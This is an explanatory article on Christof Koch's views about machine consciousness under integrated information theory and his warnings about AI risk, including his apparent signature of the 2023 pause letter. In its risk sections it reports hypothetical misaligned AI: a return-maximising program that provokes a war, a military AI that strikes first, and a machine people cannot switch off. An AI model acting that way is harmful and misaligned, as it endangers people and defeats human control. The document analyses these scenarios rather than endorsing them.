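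These rings consist of ordinary logical operations, so IIT does not rule out consciousness in digital circuits as such. A computer scores low because of how engineers arrange its gates. The revised formula from Tononi's group would give the rings zero because they are deterministic. Mayeux's proof does not cover slightly unreliable rings, which could have a positive score under that formula.

### Replacing a brain neuron by neuron

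Functionalists often appeal to a thought experiment that the philosopher David Chalmers popularised, in which surgeons replace a person's neurons one at a time with electronic parts that do the same job. The person's behaviour never changes, and it seems implausible that experience would vanish along the way.

Koch can accept this if the parts keep the brain's wiring, because the result would be a neuromorphic brain. Shanahan (2015), in *Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence*, rules out that answer with a version of the thought experiment aimed directly at Tononi and Koch. Tiny robots send each neuron's inputs to an external computer, which calculates the response and sends it back. As more neurons are simulated this way, the connections between them also move into software. Under IIT, the person's Φ falls almost to zero, although the person still insists that they are conscious.

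Shanahan imagines this happening to Tononi without his knowledge. The simulated Tononi defends IIT as before, until a scan shows him that his own brain is a digital simulation. He would then have to distrust the scan, deny his own consciousness or give up his objection to functionalism, and Shanahan thinks he would do the last. Shanahan also imagines offering the original Tononi $10,000 to be tortured while simulated, with the memory wiped before his biological neurons take over again. If IIT is right, he would feel no pain, but Shanahan doubts that any supporter of the theory would accept the offer.

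The more serious point is about self-knowledge. Matching chains of cause and effect lead the real and simulated Tononi to say the same things. Neither has measured his own Φ, so it is hard to see why one of them would know that he is conscious and the other would be mistaken.

*Only what exists can cause* (2022), a paper on free will that Koch wrote with Tononi and others, offers an answer to this. It argues that when a conscious person decides to act, the experience itself is the cause, and the neurons are not a separate cause alongside it. On this account, the simulation's words would come from a collection of tiny entities, which the paper calls "dust", so the two chains of causes do not match after all. But anyone who doubts IIT will also doubt this account of causation, and talking to the simulation could not settle the disagreement.

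Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on neural networks, used the simpler version of the thought experiment in a January 2025 interview with Andrew Marr on the British radio station LBC. Marr asked whether AI might already be conscious, and Hinton said yes. Hinton then asked whether Marr would still be conscious if someone replaced one of his brain cells with a piece of nanotechnology that behaved the same way. *I Believe They're Already Conscious* (Osmar, 2026), a post on an advocacy website, attributes the same belief to Hinton in stronger words. The thought experiment supports the idea, which Koch shares, that something other than a biological neuron could take part in consciousness. It does not show that language models are conscious, because nobody made them by replacing parts of a brain.

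### How well supported IIT is

Koch's certainty depends on IIT, so the theory's standing among scientists matters. In September 2023, 124 researchers signed an open letter calling it pseudoscience, partly on the grounds that nobody could test it. Koch told Nautilus that this charge was "just baloney" and attributed the hostility to the theory's unfamiliar metaphysics. In Nature Neuroscience in 2025, critics argued that experiments presented as tests of IIT do not test its central claims, and Tononi and colleagues replied that the critics were judging the theory by functionalist assumptions. Experiments on brains cannot directly test the claim that no computer running today's software is conscious.

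The letter followed the first results of an experiment by the Cogitate Consortium, which published the full study in Nature in April 2025. Supporters of IIT and the workspace theory had agreed on the design and recorded their predictions in advance. The consortium showed 256 people clearly visible images, including faces and objects, for different lengths of time, and recorded their brain activity with functional MRI, magnetoencephalography and electrodes inside the skull. IIT predicted that areas at the back of the cortex would represent the image for as long as it was visible and stay synchronised with one another. The workspace theory predicted a burst of activity towards the front when the image appeared and another when it vanished.

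The results contradicted parts of both theories. Activity at the back of the cortex lasted as long as the image, as IIT predicted, but the sustained synchronisation it also predicted did not appear. The second burst that the workspace theory predicted was mostly missing, and the front of the cortex carried information about some features of the image but not others.

In the 2024 Nautilus interview, Koch called the outcome "very clear", saying that two of the three experiments favoured the back of the brain. In his 2025 essay, he wrote that the contest was unresolved because the evidence partly conflicted, which is closer to what the consortium reported. Even a clear result in favour of the back of the brain would have supported his view of computers only indirectly, because a theory can place consciousness there without involving Φ.

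### Other current views

Supporters of the workspace theory have become more interested in language models. Dehaene and Naccache (2026) write that consciousness, as their theory defines it, is "nothing that could not be mimicked in machines". They require a conscious system to make information available for flexible use and to monitor itself. They welcomed research suggesting that something like a workspace has emerged inside models such as Claude. Koch would regard this as a finding about software that has no bearing on whether the machine feels anything.

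*Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* (2026) proposes a stricter functionalist standard, under which a system must reproduce the brain's internal organisation and respond in the same way when someone intervenes on its parts. Lookup tables and unfolded networks fail this standard. A stored-program computer may pass, depending on how its hardware and software are organised together, whereas Koch considers only the hardware.

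Many researchers expect conscious machines or leave the matter open. *AI and Consciousness* (Schwitzgebel, 2026) cites a 2024 survey of 582 AI researchers, of whom 25 per cent expected AI consciousness within ten years and 70 per cent by 2100. The respondents' field cannot settle the question, but their opinions show how much Koch disagrees with the people who build the systems.

The neuroscientist Anil Seth is closer to Koch. In *The Mythology Of Conscious AI*, Seth (2026) argues that consciousness is more likely to be a property of life than of computation. He and Koch agree about today's chatbots for different reasons, and they could disagree about a neuromorphic machine. Koch thinks the right wiring would be enough, but if consciousness depends on being alive, a silicon copy of the brain's wiring might still feel nothing. Seth shares Koch's worry about machine rights, warning that people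 might be unable to switch off a machine that acts against their interests. He also warns that treating machines that seem conscious as if they had no feelings could brutalise people.

In 2026 Seth, Tononi and the philosopher Ned Block published a Nature article titled "Three reasons why AI is not conscious and perhaps never will be". The article, as quoted by Fleming, concludes that silicon-based AI is "unlikely to be or become conscious", however intelligent it is. This is a weaker claim than Koch's "never", which Koch derives from the theory Tononi created.

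## Koch's warnings about AI and the 2023 pause letter

Koch believes that computers feel nothing, but he still worries about what they might do. He was already warning about AI in 2015, seven years before ChatGPT's release, and his reasons concerned goals, competition and war rather than IIT. Since then he has come to expect machines to match people sooner than he first estimated, and he has supported several different remedies.

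### The 2015 review of *Superintelligence*

In 2014 the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, a book about what might happen once AI outthinks people in practically every field. Koch reviewed it a year later in the Scientific American article *Will Artificial Intelligence Surpass Our Own?* He recommended the opening and closing chapters and told readers they would come away "unsettled, if not downright frightened."

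Koch accepted the book's main argument. People differ in intelligence, and no law of nature prevents anything from being more intelligent than the cleverest of them. He saw no principle that would stop engineers from building a machine more intelligent than anyone alive, and he thought competition between governments and companies would push them to do so. Such machines would probably improve themselves, partly by rewriting their own code. Koch quoted the mathematician I. J. Good, who argued in 1965 that this could set off an "intelligence explosion". Designing machines is an intellectual task, so a machine that surpassed people at all such tasks could design a better machine.

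Koch also agreed with Bostrom that the danger depends on a machine's goals and not on how smart it is. Bostrom's best-known example is an AI whose only goal is to make paper clips and which turns the whole planet into factories for them. Koch thought that much simpler programs could also be a grave threat, without hating anyone or understanding much about the world. He imagined one whose only goal was to maximise return on investment. It might calculate that a war would move share prices, trigger one, and make billions by hedging stocks in the affected industries. A military AI connected to nuclear missiles might strike first because it had calculated that more of its country's citizens would die if it waited.

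Koch did not think a list of rules would solve the problem. His example was the first of Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, which forbids a robot to harm a human or, through inaction, let one come to harm. A machine that followed it might have to prevent all armed conflict, or shut down polluting industries even if that caused a ten-year depression. It would also have to be settled whether the law covered fetuses and patients in a coma. People disagree about such questions, and Koch asked whether an AI should follow the US Constitution, the Chinese Communist Party or Iran's mullahs.

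Koch objected to Bostrom's confidence about what a superintelligence could do. Bostrom assumed that any true superintelligence could eliminate the risks from asteroids and natural pandemics, and that it would spread through the entire universe. Koch wrote that taking all this as given "seems absurd". In his view, the laws of physics allow far too many kinds of behaviour for anyone to tell from them which to expect.

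Koch's remedy was a science of intelligence. He wanted researchers to study how human intelligence evolved, how it develops in childhood, and how it relates to emotion, motivation and consciousness. They could then try to deduce what a machine intelligence might be able to do and what goals it might have. He thought effective controls would be possible only after this work.

Koch's own example of the investment program is a problem for this proposal. The program is dangerous because its makers gave it a bad goal, and a theory of how children become intelligent would not obviously have helped them choose a better one. Koch also expected the lack of a science of intelligence to hold back the development of general AI, but engineers have since made AI far more capable without such a science.

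### Brain implants

In 2016 Koch gave an interview in Seattle to the science journalist John Horgan, who quoted from it the following year in Scientific American's *Do We Need Brain Implants to Keep Up with Robots?* Koch was worried about inequality, political instability, nuclear terrorism and war, and feared that science might make them worse. He expected automation to put 3.5 million American drivers out of work and doubted that they could all become Java programmers. If society didn't look after them, he said, they might get angry. He also repeated the example of the investment program, which he said "doesn't want to take over the world" but which this time provoked a war to raise the price of defence stocks.

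Koch was gloomier in a 2017 talk at the GeekWire Summit, a technology conference. According to GeekWire (2017), he said that human-level AI was clearly decades away, not centuries, and that the change might come too fast for people or societies to cope. He said truck drivers, taxi drivers and fast-food workers would probably lose their jobs first, and life would become more hectic for everyone still working. If things went badly, he expected more inequality, social instability and wars fought with thinking weapons. He doubted that two intelligent species, one biological and one artificial, could share the planet.

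Koch suggested that people might keep up with AI by improving their own brains, which he called "one way we can continue to compete against our own creation". He made the same case in an October 2017 essay for The Wall Street Journal, whose summary line calls brain-enhancing technologies "essential to avoid a dystopian future". Horgan reports that Koch considered methods that work from outside the skull, such as magnetic stimulation, but did not think they would be enough. Devices would have to record from and control individual neurons, which for now requires surgery. He hoped that implants would eventually let people learn skills and facts effortlessly, or join two brains into one conscious mind, which according to IIT would happen with enough connections between them. He called for a "crash program" to develop safe, cheap and durable devices.

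Horgan objected that criminals, who already break into phones and laptops, might use implants to break into brains, and that governments might use implants to read and control minds. He also suspected that Koch was looking for a grand justification for the BRAIN Initiative, a multi-billion-dollar federal research program that helped fund the Allen Institute.

Horgan's main objection was that nobody was close to doing what Koch described. Researchers had been trying to treat mental illness with brain technology for more than half a century, with little success. To write a skill into a brain, they would first need to know the neural code, the rules by which patterns of electrical activity carry perceptions, memories and decisions. Horgan knew that was far off because Koch himself had told him, more than a dozen years earlier, that the code for hearing differs from the code for smell and that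 there may be no universal principle.

Koch partly conceded the point about timing. He told GeekWire that surgical technology can take a decade or two to get from the laboratory to the operating room, and that the regulatory hurdles were big. If human-level AI was several decades away, a crash program might just have been ready in time. Its chances are much lower if AI arrives sooner, as Koch later expected. Better brains would also do little about the investment program, because its goal makes it dangerous however intelligent its owners are.

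### What the pause letter asked for

On 22 March 2023, about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter about the race to build larger AI models. The letter called on all AI labs to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It called for the pause to be public and verifiable, and for governments to impose a moratorium if the labs would not agree to one quickly.

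During the pause, the labs and independent experts were to write shared safety rules, which outside experts would audit. The signatories also asked for new regulators, tracking of large stocks of computing power, a way to mark AI-generated content, liability for harm, and public money for safety research. They did not ask for a halt to all AI research. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) suggested defining "more powerful than GPT-4" by the amount of computation used in training. It cited a precedent from the 1970s, when biologists suspended some experiments on recombinant DNA until they had agreed on safety rules.

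Koch could support all this without changing his views on consciousness. In the letter, the signatories refer to "digital minds" and ask whether people should develop nonhuman minds that might "outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us", but they don't claim that these minds would feel anything. Another signatory, Erik Hoel, also thinks that language models are not conscious.

### The evidence that Koch signed

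*List of Signatories in the Letter*, a blog post from March 2023, lists Koch as signatory number 69 and identifies him as chief scientist of the MindScope Program at the Allen Institute. On its own, this would be poor evidence that he signed, because the early list contained false names. Gorrell, in *"Ja Rule" "Signed" The AI Open Letter Today*, reported that Bill Gates and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had appeared at the top before publication. An officer of the Future of Life Institute told Gorrell that both signatures were fake and that staff had removed them and tightened their checks. Altman's name then reappeared, and the rapper Ja Rule's name appeared too. The Asia Business Daily's *'Letter Urging AI Development Halt with Musk Participation'... Controversy over 'Fake Signatures'* reports two more false signatures, those of the Chinese president Xi Jinping and Yann LeCun, then Meta's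 chief AI scientist, who publicly opposed the letter.

The institute stopped displaying new names while its staff caught up with the checking. Someone posted a copy of the list from that time to a Google group as *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. It lacks a Meta employee who is on the blog's copy, so the staff may have been correcting individual entries. Koch's entry is identical in both copies.

The best evidence that Koch's signature is genuine comes from the Future of Life Institute's PDF of the letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). It names about 110 of the most prominent signatories, out of 27,565 signatures in total, and includes Koch with the same job title. The PDF dates from 5 May, more than a month after the trouble with false names, so the staff had reason to be careful when they chose his name for the short list. The job title was also correct, although a prankster could have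 looked it up. IEEE Spectrum's *Neuro expert Christof Koch weighs AI progress against its potential threats* (2023), an interview from 19 April, likewise describes him as chief scientist of the MindScope Program.

A notice on the letter's page in March said that Future of Life Institute staff had "independently and directly verified" the signatures near the top, and the FAQ of 31 March says that those at the top are genuine. Neither defines where the top ends, but Koch was 69th on a list of more than 1,100. The institute says that, for its open letters in general, every published signature goes through an email check, filters for spam and duplicates, and a staff review. It counts a signature as verified only if staff have also been in direct contact with the person or found a public declaration.

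Koch very probably signed the pause letter, though the evidence comes from the Future of Life Institute and not from him. No known public statement by Koch confirms or denies it. The institute's current page for the letter, which has 31,810 signatures, gives an address for anyone listed by mistake. None of the reported corrections to the list of signatories concerns Koch.

Koch's signature is also limited evidence of what he thought. The institute's staff wrote the letter after consulting the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the heads of several nonprofits. The other signatories first learned of it when the staff asked them to sign, and according to the FAQ, not all of them agreed with every part.

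### After the letter

The labs did not pause. The Future of Life Institute's press release *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023) cited hearings in the US Congress, emergency meetings at the White House and a tougher draft of the EU's AI law. In it, Gary Marcus, a psychologist who had signed the letter, said there had been a lot of talk but no new laws. The release included statements from eight prominent signatories, but not from Koch. In *Author of 'pause AI' letter reflects on its impact*, Albergotti (2023) wrote that companies and consumers had only sped up their adoption of AI.

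Koch's interview with IEEE Spectrum, four weeks after the letter, gives a better idea of his own thinking at the time. He said that fewer and fewer people were arguing that artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match people at any intellectual task, would never arrive. Much as he had written in 2015, he thought AGI was ill defined because nobody understands intelligence well enough to define it. But he found it remarkable that ChatGPT could write a program and then explain it line by line.

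Koch may have signed other open letters on AI, but no evidence has emerged that he did. In April 2023 the Association for Mathematical Consciousness Science organised one that would have suited his interests, *The Responsible Development of AI Agenda Needs to Include Consciousness Research*. Its signatories cited the pause letter and asked the tech sector, scientists and society to take seriously the need to speed up consciousness research so that AI research would not "wander alone". The next month the Center for AI Safety published its *Statement on AI Risk*, a one-sentence call to make reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority.

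The Future of Life Institute's 2025 Statement on Superintelligence goes further than the pause letter, calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* reports that the signatories include five Nobel laureates, religious leaders, and politicians from left and right.

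### Empathy and the people behind AI

Koch gave his clearest short statement of the danger in a May 2024 interview with the Allen Institute. Asked whether people should worry about AI over the next five to ten years, he said yes. He argued that humans dominate the planet because they are the most aggressive and intelligent species, not because they are the wisest. He said that people are now designing creatures that may be smarter than they are, and that sooner or later someone will use them in war. He considered whether they are conscious "less relevant", and worried instead about their intelligence and the intentions of whoever sets it loose.

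He then suggested that superintelligent machines, if they were conscious, might feel empathy for people, and that this might save humanity as a species, "but probably not eight billion of us". This was a tentative answer to a question he had asked in 2015 about whether feeling anything would make a difference to how an AI acts.

Koch thinks that conventional computers cannot be conscious, so the machines companies are building would lack this possible restraint. On his view, they may therefore be more dangerous than machines that feel. But consciousness does not guarantee empathy. Humans are conscious, and Koch had just described them as the most aggressive species on the planet. He did not propose building conscious machines as a safety measure.

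The damage to human relationships that Koch warned of in his 2026 interviews would not take a superintelligence.

### His forecasts and remedies compared

Koch has never given a precise date for human-level AI, but he has come to expect it sooner. The 2019 entry below comes from the subtitle of his Scientific American article that year, and the danger and remedy for 2023 come from the pause letter.

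| Year | When AI might match people | Danger | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Far off, but possibly this century | Programs with badly chosen goals, up to and including nuclear war | A science of intelligence |
| 2017 | Decades away, not centuries | Lost jobs, inequality, war, a rival intelligent species | Brain implants |
| 2019 | Within our lifetimes | The end of humankind's future | None |
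| 2023 | No date, but few people still say never | A race between labs that ends in loss of control | A six-month pause, audits and regulation |
| 2024 | "Probably very soon" | Superior intelligence, its use in war, and the people who deploy it | None |

By late 2026, AI agents were often finishing software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. The 2017 forecast of "decades" was too long for this kind of work. The 2019 forecast has held up better, partly because "within our lifetimes" covers a wide range of dates.

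In 2024 Koch said that computers would be able to do "everything we can do", but they cannot yet. His 2015 description of general intelligence included skiing down a mountain and driving a car. A language model cannot ski because it has no body. Koch also expected in 2015 that driverless cars and trucks would become the norm within a decade, but in 2025 people were still driving nearly all cars and trucks.

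The dangers Koch named changed less than the remedies he proposed. He mentioned war in 2015, 2016, 2017 and 2024, and each time he traced the danger to a machine's instructions or its users. A science of intelligence and a new generation of brain implants would both take many years to develop, so they made more sense as remedies when he thought human-level AI was far away. The pause was meant to allow more time, but six months would have been far too short to develop either.
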